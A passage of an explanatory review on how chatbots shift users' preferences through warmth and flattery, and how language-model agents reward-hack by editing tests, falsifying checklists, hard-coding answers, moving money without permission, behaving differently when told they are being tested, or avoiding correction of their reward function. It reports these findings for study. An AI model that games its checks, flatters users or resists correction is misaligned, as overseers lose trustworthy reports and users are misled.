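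Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm settings. It grew over the month in every group, and faster with warmer chatbots, even as people found those chatbots less engaging.

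At the end, people who had talked to the warm versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than people who had talked to the cold ones, after adjustment for their answers at the start. In the single-session study, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not significant.

Sadness grew mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the approaching end may explain much of the increase. The researchers also classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Some people would show that pattern by chance, so the comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

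The behavioural evidence was weaker than the survey evidence. Participants could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Participants were twice as likely to do so after a month as after one session, but the rate did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold settings.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found no proof of true attachment or behavioural addiction to chatbots and robots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

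The warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' experiment improved people's mood by 2.5 points more per conversation than the cold ones, and this benefit also faded. After a month, the warm chatbots had made no measurable difference to loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing. They had a larger effect on beliefs. People moved 14.5 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool, and 4.9 points towards believing that AI systems are conscious. The shift in beliefs about consciousness did not occur after a single session.

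### Values that moved for one task

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift people's values without deliberately pushing them towards a relationship, as warmth does. In the preregistered study, 200 US adults wrote advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should move to another city for a better-paid job or stay in a city their partner likes. After each piece of advice, they completed a values questionnaire, which was scored by comparing the weight they gave to personal concerns, such as independence and achievement, with the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

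Participants encountered AI only at the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and a fourth read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think, without recommending a choice or promoting any value.

All three chatbot groups moved towards personal concerns compared with the readers, by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6. People placed more weight on their own success, but their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the readers were close to zero. About a third of the narrowing came from a gradual rise among the readers, and the rest from a fall in the chatbot groups. Groups of 50 are too small to rule out a slight lasting shift.

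The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent thinking about the dilemma may have contributed to the change in participants' values. Participants' ratings of the chatbots did not significantly predict whose values moved. This suggests that training on such ratings would not favour a chatbot that moved people's values more, though the study may have been too small to detect a link.

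A short conversation designed to persuade can have a lasting effect. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people talked for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements. Their judgements changed for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

### Flattery and other people

Flattery changes how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight rounds of chat, the flattered participants rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than the others did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the replies 0.46 points higher for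 quality and were 0.61 points more inclined to return to the chatbot.

Two further experiments with 1,605 people used imagined conflicts and found larger effects on judgement. Telling people that a reply came from AI instead of a person made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

These experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, because the other chatbot disapproved. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured the effects immediately after one exchange.

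*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems in a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had none. A second model call removed affirming language from the neutral version's replies.

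Participants preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. The flattered group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although it spent just as much time with other people. Flattery had no significant effect on how well participants felt other people understood them.

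The two long trials had different results on whether people come to feel better understood by a chatbot. That feeling grew over three weeks with Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering chatbot but declined over four weeks in every group in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. Differences in measurement may partly explain this, since Ibrahim and colleagues asked after each conversation, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked weekly and combined the answers with those about feeling connected.

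### How much flattery people reward

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

But users don't reward ever more flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 398 people to use one of four versions of a GPT-5.4 model for either policy discussions or help with emails. When a simulated user argued for wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one. Participants rated the accurate version the least respectful and the least satisfying. They rated the two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, and changed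 their opinions about equally often with all four.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that more flattery than usual can put people off. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some of them then consulted a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot mostly raised arguments for the side the person already favoured. Yet it moved choices away from people's initial leanings, narrowing the gap between those who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also gave them useful information.

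A more flattering version of the chatbot weakened this moderating effect. People enjoyed that version less and found it less useful, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The willingness measure affected which chatbot they would get, so it is better evidence of demand than a stated intention.

These results fit the curve Kirk and colleagues found for warmth. Approval rises as a chatbot becomes friendlier, then levels off or falls once it is about as friendly as current models. Training on the average user's approval would therefore penalize a blunt, accurate chatbot more reliably than it would produce an extreme flatterer. A small group of users can still reward much more flattery without this being visible in the average, as happened with Williams and colleagues' simulated users.

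### Moods, preferences and the company's score

A change in preference should affect what someone chooses after the mood of the conversation has passed. The table sorts the main effects by whether they meet that standard.

| Effect | Size | When researchers measured it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better mood with a warm chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | 2.5 points out of 100 | Straight after each conversation | Passing mood |
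| More weight on personal concerns (Rahman and colleagues) | 0.31–0.43 points, answers from 1 to 6 | Straight after, and again one task later | Passing shift in priorities |
| Feeling more in the right (Cheng and colleagues) | 1.03 points on a 7-point scale | Straight after one conversation | Changed judgement of one conflict, duration unknown |
| Weaker preference for friends' advice over a chatbot's (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | Weekly for three weeks | Probably a changed preference |
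| Greater intention to seek AI companionship (Kirk and colleagues) | 5.8 points out of 100 | After four weeks | Probably a changed preference |

Measured in standard deviations, the shift in value priorities was two to three times as large as the shift in where people would seek advice (0.19), though the two studies calculated this differently. So a large effect straight after a conversation is a poor guide to what will last. A short-lived effect can still matter if the person acts on it before it fades. When Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had talked to the disapproving chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the flattering one.

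The two probable changes in preference are uncertain because nobody measured them after a break from the chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a similar problem. People who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person next time, but they chose immediately afterward, so the recent conversation may have swayed them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present better evidence of a lasting effect in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and met more people in person, and it was still less lonely two weeks after returning to AI. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help, so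 their habits may have changed without any change in what they wanted.

Whether a company's training would reinforce these effects depends on what the company measures. Thumbs-up ratings of single replies would reward warmth when it is newest and most appealing, and would also reward replies that please users by telling them they were right. Ratings collected over a month would reward warmth less, since its lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4. Measuring usage could have the opposite effect, because the intention to seek AI companionship rose after a month of warm conversations but not detectably after a single conversation. A company that optimized long-term use might therefore gain from creating that desire, even while its users enjoyed each conversation less. That would be a present incentive in Krueger and colleagues' sense only if the intention led people to use the chatbot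 more. Kirk and colleagues paid participants to attend, so their experiment could not show how many would have come back on their own.

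## Language-model agents that can edit what they are scored on

Training on users' ratings changes a chatbot from one version to the next. A language model can also change the state its objective measures while it is running, without further training, either because its outputs come back to it as inputs or because it can edit the files that determine its score.

### Outputs that return as inputs

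A language model's context window is all the text it can read when it produces its next output, including its instructions, earlier exchanges and any files it has opened. Suppose a company tells a model to write social media posts that get as much engagement as possible. If a post and readers' reactions to it go into the context window, the model can identify what drew the most replies and write a stronger version.

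Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and two co-authors studied this loop in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). As the model rewrote its posts, engagement from simulated readers rose, and so did the posts' toxicity. They use the term in-context reward hacking for cases where a model pursues an objective through such a loop and causes harmful side effects. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout, and its behavior changes because it can draw on the record of earlier attempts.

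The paper distinguishes two mechanisms. In output refinement, the model uses feedback to improve an earlier output, such as a post. In policy refinement, it changes its approach to the task. For example, a model told to pay an invoice might get an error because the account holds too little money, then move money from another account without permission. A test that asks for a single reply would miss both problems, because the first post may be inoffensive and the first plan permitted. Methods such as MONA limit what a model learns from later rewards in training, so they don't directly limit what it does with feedback it can read.

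### Rising marks for an essay

In the posts example, the engagement count may be accurate, and the harm comes from what it leaves out. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether the score itself can become inaccurate. They had a language model revise each of 23 college application essays five times. A second copy of the model scored each version out of 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. Human readers, three per version, scored the essays against the same rubric without seeing earlier versions.

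With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks started close to the human marks and climbed well above them, while the human marks fell at the end. The judge's and human marks agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation. In a published sample, the second revision made small changes, putting stronger adjectives into the opening paragraph and adding two closing sentences that spelled out the moral, and the judge raised its mark for depth from 7 to 9. The model then returned the text unchanged, and the judge cut its mark for details from 9 to 7.

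When Pan and colleagues showed the essays one at a time to a copy of GPT-3.5 without the earlier exchanges, its marks stayed close to the human ones. The inflation also depended on the writer and the judge seeing the same amount of history. When one saw three earlier rounds and the other saw only one, the gap from the human marks was no longer statistically significant. The score therefore depended on the shared conversation, which the two copies wrote together, as well as on the essay. The researchers suspect that copies of a model with the same history misinterpret the rubric in the same ways.

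GPT-4's marks were less inflated, and human graders gave its later revisions higher marks. Both models are now several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is today. A developer can still easily guard against inflated marks by taking the final mark from a judge that has not seen the conversation.

### A checklist that the model fills in

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested policy refinement with four OpenAI models. In one task, a checklist file recorded which parts of a research project the model had completed. Some parts were unfinished and it was too late to do them, so the model could get a high reward only by editing the file to make the work look complete.

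GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts. The researchers then showed the model its reward after each attempt and asked it to reflect on how to do better, keeping all the attempts in one context window. With this setup, GPT-4o mini edited the checklist in 2% of runs, and other models did so in up to 97%. More capable models edited it more often and after fewer rounds.

Extra attempts alone can't explain the 2% success rate. With no successes in 10,000 attempts, the chance of success per attempt is probably no higher than 0.03%, and ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed in only 0.3% of runs. The researchers deliberately made a high reward impossible to earn honestly, so the rates show what models can discover through reflection, not how often they would falsify a checklist in ordinary work.

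In a harder task, the models could edit the program that calculated their reward. None did so through reflection alone. After McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on successful attempts it had found through reflection, it occasionally edited the program in two of three training runs.

### Changing the scorer or what it sees

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt its score. The reward function is the program that turns information about the state into a number. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes that program or the feedback that trains it, for instance by sending itself a fake update that makes the program always award the maximum. An agent tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but falsifies the information the program receives,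 as a self-driving car would if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The simulated cleaner that covered dirt to hide it from the sensor also tampered with its inputs.

Developers usually score a coding agent with automated tests, which run the agent's code and check the results. These tests are the agent's reward function. An agent that rewrites a test, or the answer a test expects, is tampering with the reward function. An agent that makes its code return false results to an unchanged test is tampering with the inputs. A program that stores the answers to the tests is harder to classify, because the tests correctly show that it passes those cases but give it a high score even though it fails on everything else.

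Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy in which the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing directly by rewriting the function, because it judges the results by the old version. But if it foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one, even from legitimate correction. In their example, a user wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. An agent that takes future changes into account avoids the user, who would correct the program, and keeps gathering rocks, while one designed to ignore the effects of such changes accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

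### How often coding agents cheat

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that no correct solution could pass. In one task, the right answer was 2 and the altered test expected 3. They told the models to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had cheated, and they did not have to guess at its motives. GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks in large codebases when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short algorithm problems with one wrong expected answer.

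Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including some that left the tests unchanged. Some models evidently understood what they were doing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, in which one model looks for the "simplest hack".

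Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easy, the opposite of the pattern in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. This may be because only the difficulty of the shortcut varies when the intended work is impossible, and a model can find a shortcut more easily in code it understands.

Cheating is much rarer when an honest solution can pass. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three companies' coding agents 145 solvable problems and access to the test files. In 435 attempts, the agents hard-coded answers to specific tests four times and edited the test files to change the testing once, although the solution submitted in that case was correct. On another nine problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, the agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts. The researchers separately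 counted partial solutions that worked for many of the tests but not in general. Claude Code submitted these on about a fifth of the solvable problems.

Newer models generally cheat less in tests of this kind. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

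A model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested, so test results should be read with caution. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post, reports tentative results from a few days' work. Across a set of tasks that tempt models to take shortcuts, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one of the few tasks where Fable 5.2 often cheated, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring system, Fable 5.2 exploited the weakness.

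### Instructions and a way to stop

Clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but their effect varies between models and tasks. Zhong and colleagues compared loose and strict instructions. In both, they told the model to implement the description and not modify the tests. In the strict version, they also told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. In a separate experiment, they let the model end the task by flagging it for a human. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

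| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, large codebases | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, large codebases | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag a human | GPT-5, large codebases | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag a human | o3, large codebases | 49% | 12% |

The option to flag a human helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It probably works by giving the model an honest way to finish. Without one, an agent that keeps failing the tests has to go on trying, which is the same pressure that produces policy refinement. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

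Anthropic's results from instructing models not to cheat are also mixed. The instructions lowered Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0% and Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Developers can also have another model look for cheating. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case on the solvable problems and wrongly flagged one honest solution. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% in large codebases. Some of the cheating they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the software compatible with older versions.

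### Placing the measure out of reach

Instructions don't prevent an agent from editing the tests. A developer can instead make the test files read-only, or let the agent edit them and restore the originals before scoring. Zhong and colleagues restored the originals in what they called their read-only condition. This resembles the proposal to judge plans by the current reward function, except that the developer enforces it from outside, whatever the agent's design. Restoring the tests was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing them, but it could not stop models from writing code that treated a test as a special case.

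Completely hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, since an agent cannot tailor its code to tests it has never seen. But it also lowered performance on ordinary tasks, because programmers use tests to find their mistakes. Making the test files read-only kept that benefit. Restricting access also helps when an agent can look up answers. The US standards agency NIST describes an evaluation in which models searched the internet for the answers to benchmark questions, and blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered their performance by about 15%.

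A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the held-out tests combined features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test might require both in a single query. The written description required these combinations, so a program that followed it would pass both sets.

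Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the held-out ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on them than on the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests as its compiler. Giving agents more steps to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

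Not all of the gap is cheating, although Zhao and colleagues treat it all as reward hacking. An agent can honestly build each feature and still fail to make them work together. The gap was larger for weaker models, which fits this explanation, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on impossible tasks. Whatever its cause, the gap measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

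Held-out tests can also miss problems. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed both sets of tests, and a few honest solutions failed a held-out test because of an overlooked case. Held-out tests would protect even less if developers repeatedly used the scores to choose agents. Even if the agents never saw the tests, selection would favour whichever ones happened to pass, much as population-based training favoured learners that had changed their environment.

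### No saved copy of a user

Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence their users' moods to get more likes. They would count this as reward tampering if the intended task is to provide useful content. The remedies for test files are much harder to apply to users' moods.

Restoring a test file works because the developer has an exact copy from before the agent started. Even if a platform has a complete record of what someone clicked last year, it can't restore their tastes the same way. Loading the old clicks into the recommender would change what it shows without changing what the person now enjoys. People who turned off X's algorithm did not return to the views of those who had never used it.

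A company can't protect a user's beliefs from a chatbot the way it can protect tests from a coding agent, by making them read-only. The coding agent can do its whole job without changing the tests, but a chatbot that explains something has to change what the user believes. The company would have to allow some kinds of influence and block others, and file permissions don't show how to do that.

People outside the feedback loop can partly serve as a held-out test. The human readers in the essay experiment could mark each revision fairly because they had seen none of the conversation. A company could ask people who have never used its chatbot to check whether its replies are accurate. But they could not know what a particular user would have wanted if that user had not spent months talking to the chatbot.

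Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring an agent by the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Path-specific objectives take a similar approach to users' tastes. Both use a forecast in place of the missing copy, and a developer has no original to check the forecast against, as they would with a restored file.

Even with an exact copy of a person's earlier tastes, a developer would still have to decide whether to use those or the later ones. A developer who finds that an agent has rewritten a test can usually assume that the original was right, or correct it if it was wrong. But a person's later tastes may be better than their earlier ones, as with the listener who came to enjoy a difficult composer.

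## An assistant that can change whose wishes it serves

Even if a developer knew a person's tastes exactly and could forecast how every action of an assistant would change them, the developer would still have to decide whether the assistant should serve the person's current tastes or their later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Russell, Dragan and two colleagues, 2024) assumes the developer has this knowledge and finds that the problem remains.

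Its main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him go back to his earlier views. The natural Bob never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. The influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one. They score the system's actions as follows:

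| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

### When the reward function changes

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. The paper replaces it with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which the reward function can change and the agent's actions can change it. The framework separates the part of the state that determines how a person evaluates things, including their tastes, beliefs and moods, and calls it $\theta$. The rest of the state is $s$. An action $a$ can change both, according to the probabilities

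$$\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a).$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, so the same event can have different rewards. Showing Bob a conspiracy video has a reward of −100 under one $\theta$ and 100 under the other.

A policy is optimal with respect to a given $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy for the natural Bob never shows conspiracy theories, while the best policy for the influenced Bob always shows them. Tastes can change without causing ambiguity. If someone comes to enjoy all music twice as much, the same policy is still best for them.

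### Which Bob should judge

Adding Bob's tastes to the state and writing a single reward function that depends on them does not avoid the problem, because the function still needs a number for showing a conspiracy video to the natural Bob. The obvious choice is −100, his own score at that moment, but the influenced Bob would give the same event 100. Using −100 therefore makes the Bob of the moment the judge, which is one of the answers in dispute. The paper proves that a designer can turn any choice of judge into an ordinary reward function, if necessary by including the whole history in the state, but the designer has to make that choice first.

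Scoring each step by the person's tastes at that step gives what the paper calls the real-time reward. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's tastes at step $t$, and let $R_\theta(t)$ be the score that tastes $\theta$ give to that step. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the total is

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(0) + R_{\theta_1}(1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(H-1).$$

A recommender that maximizes clicks over many steps does roughly this, because each click reflects the user's tastes at the time. If the system leaves Bob alone, its reward is 10 per step. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, its reward is -100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. Leaving him alone yields more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing him conspiracy theories yields more over three (100 versus 30) and over any longer horizon.

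A defender of real-time reward could accept this result on the grounds that, if the numbers are right, Bob's later satisfaction outweighs his early objection, but this requires the natural Bob and the influenced Bob to use the same scale. If the natural Bob had scored the influence at −1,000, it would have taken 13 steps to become worthwhile instead of three. Both Bobs would have reason to exaggerate if they knew how the system would use their answers.

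The paper also gives a case in which a system maximizes real-time reward by influencing a person, even though both the original and the changed self prefer inaction. The original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for leaving them alone. Someone who cares only about total satisfaction might welcome this, but the researchers think the system should respect a judgement that both selves share.

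The alternative is to score every step by the person's tastes at the start, which the paper calls the initial reward:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(0) + R_{\theta_0}(1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_0}(H-1).$$

The natural Bob is now safe, because each conspiracy video scores −100 even if he would later enjoy it. Some people would also want to be held to their initial wishes. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she then asks for fast food, an assistant that follows her initial tastes refuses, as she had asked.

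But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his tastes, the same rule leads it to keep him that way. If he returned to his natural views and objected, the system would ignore him and influence him back into conspiracy theories. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on his latest tastes may not help, because if the system has kept Bob in his influenced state, he will ask to stay there.

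An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also push people away from their starting tastes. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. He does nothing to pursue this ambition, but an assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. The assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there if it goes by his initial tastes.

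Parfit doubted that anyone could judge a whole life from outside time, because every judgement is made at a particular moment in that life. He also described a present-aim theory, which says it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. The researchers consider this theory broadly equivalent to initial reward. They see their own framework as an attempt to find a timeless judge for an assistant to follow, and suspect that no correct one exists.

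### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight answers to the question of who should judge. The table gives the rule for each answer, with examples of the bad influence it permits and the good influence it rules out.

| Notion | What the assistant maximizes | Bad influence it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the person's tastes at that step | Converts Bob if the horizon is longer than two | Changes that do not pay off within the horizon |
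| Final reward | Every step's score by the tastes the person ends up with | Converts Bob even at a horizon of one | Very little, if the person approves by the end |
| Initial reward | Every step's score by the tastes the person starts with | Keeps Bob converted if he starts that way; pushes Derek into poetry | Changes that the starting tastes oppose |
| Natural shifts reward | Every step's score by the tastes the person would have had without the assistant | Pushes Derek into poetry | Improvements that those tastes oppose |
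| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave tastes to develop as they would have without the assistant | None, as the paper defines influence | Any change in how tastes develop, and often every action |
| Myopic reward | The present step's score by present tastes | Keeps a converted Bob converted; pushes Derek into poetry | Help that costs something now and pays off later |
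| Privileged reward | Every step's score by one set of tastes that the designers consider correct | Whatever those tastes favour | Whatever those tastes oppose |
| ParetoUD | Improvements on inaction to which none of the person's possible selves objects | None that any of those selves would score as a loss | Everything except inaction in Bob's case |

Final reward is appealing because people often judge an experience best in hindsight, but it lets the system change the preferences used to score its actions. If the system shows Bob one conspiracy video, the video changes him and he scores that action at 100, whereas if it does nothing, the unchanged Bob scores doing nothing at 10. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its replies is similar.

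Natural shifts reward uses the same idea as one of the safe shifts and some path-specific objectives. It protects Bob, whose tastes would have stayed natural, but fails Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet if the assistant had done nothing.

A designer who chooses privileged reward might use the wishes the person would have if they were calm, impartial and fully informed. Philosophers call such a person an ideal observer. Nobody can put a real person in that condition and ask them, so the designer would have to guess their wishes.

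The researchers propose ParetoUD, which avoids choosing between selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total is at least as high as inaction's under every reachable $\theta$. Among such policies, the assistant picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. Showing Bob a single conspiracy video lowers the natural Bob's total by 110 compared with inaction, so the assistant leaves him alone. The rule resembles the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge should be one people endorse both before and after it happens.

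*Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would probably often recommend it. The worry is fair, but inaction is guaranteed to pass only the first part of the test. The 2024 paper gives the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should therefore encourage one of the two careers. The rule permits influence when the selves agree that it helps, but they often won't agree.

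### The same numbers with a different story

A second example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energized, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, although others would say the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone.

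A rule that uses only the rewards and the probabilities of change must treat Bob and Diana the same way. If the assistant should leave one alone and influence the other, any such rule will get at least one of them wrong. The two cases differ in facts that the model omits, such as what conspiracy theories and exercise do to people. A designer could add those facts, but would have to know in advance which ones matter.

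The listener who comes to love a difficult composer could have the same scores as Bob, at first rating each piece at −100 and silence at 10, and later rating the music at 100 and silence at −100. An assistant using initial reward, natural shifts reward or ParetoUD would keep conspiracy theories from Bob, but it would also keep the composer from this listener. An assistant using real-time reward with a long enough horizon would give both of them the content that changes their preferences.

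### Why changing the horizon doesn't help

A system maximizing real-time reward doesn't influence Bob at horizons of one or two steps, which might suggest keeping horizons short. The 2024 paper supports this with a theorem about simple, deterministic environments with two sets of tastes and an irreversible change between them. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, influence is optimal at every sufficiently long horizon. As in the two-item example, the early loss is fixed while the later gain keeps growing. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he can change back, but the same reasoning applies, since the system can earn 100 per step after the change and only 10 without it.

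Short horizons can encourage other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click but makes the reader trust the site less later. A recommender with a short horizon shows the headline because it doesn't count that loss of trust, while one with a longer horizon can take it into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to remove clickbait might also be long enough for the system to score higher by making the user addicted.

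So a designer can't simply move the horizon in one direction until influence stops being optimal. In one of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence, once begun, continues to the end. Its reward is −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better plan only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. In a more contrived example, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

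It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's recommender predicted how each video would affect watch time. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers keep retraining it on the results. Each prediction includes what users watch later under the current version, and each new version improves on the last. The paper shows that, with accurate enough predictions, this process reaches the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning, although the recommender only picks the next video. Real platforms have noisier predictions and changing users, so they may not reach that policy.

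### Wanting to want something

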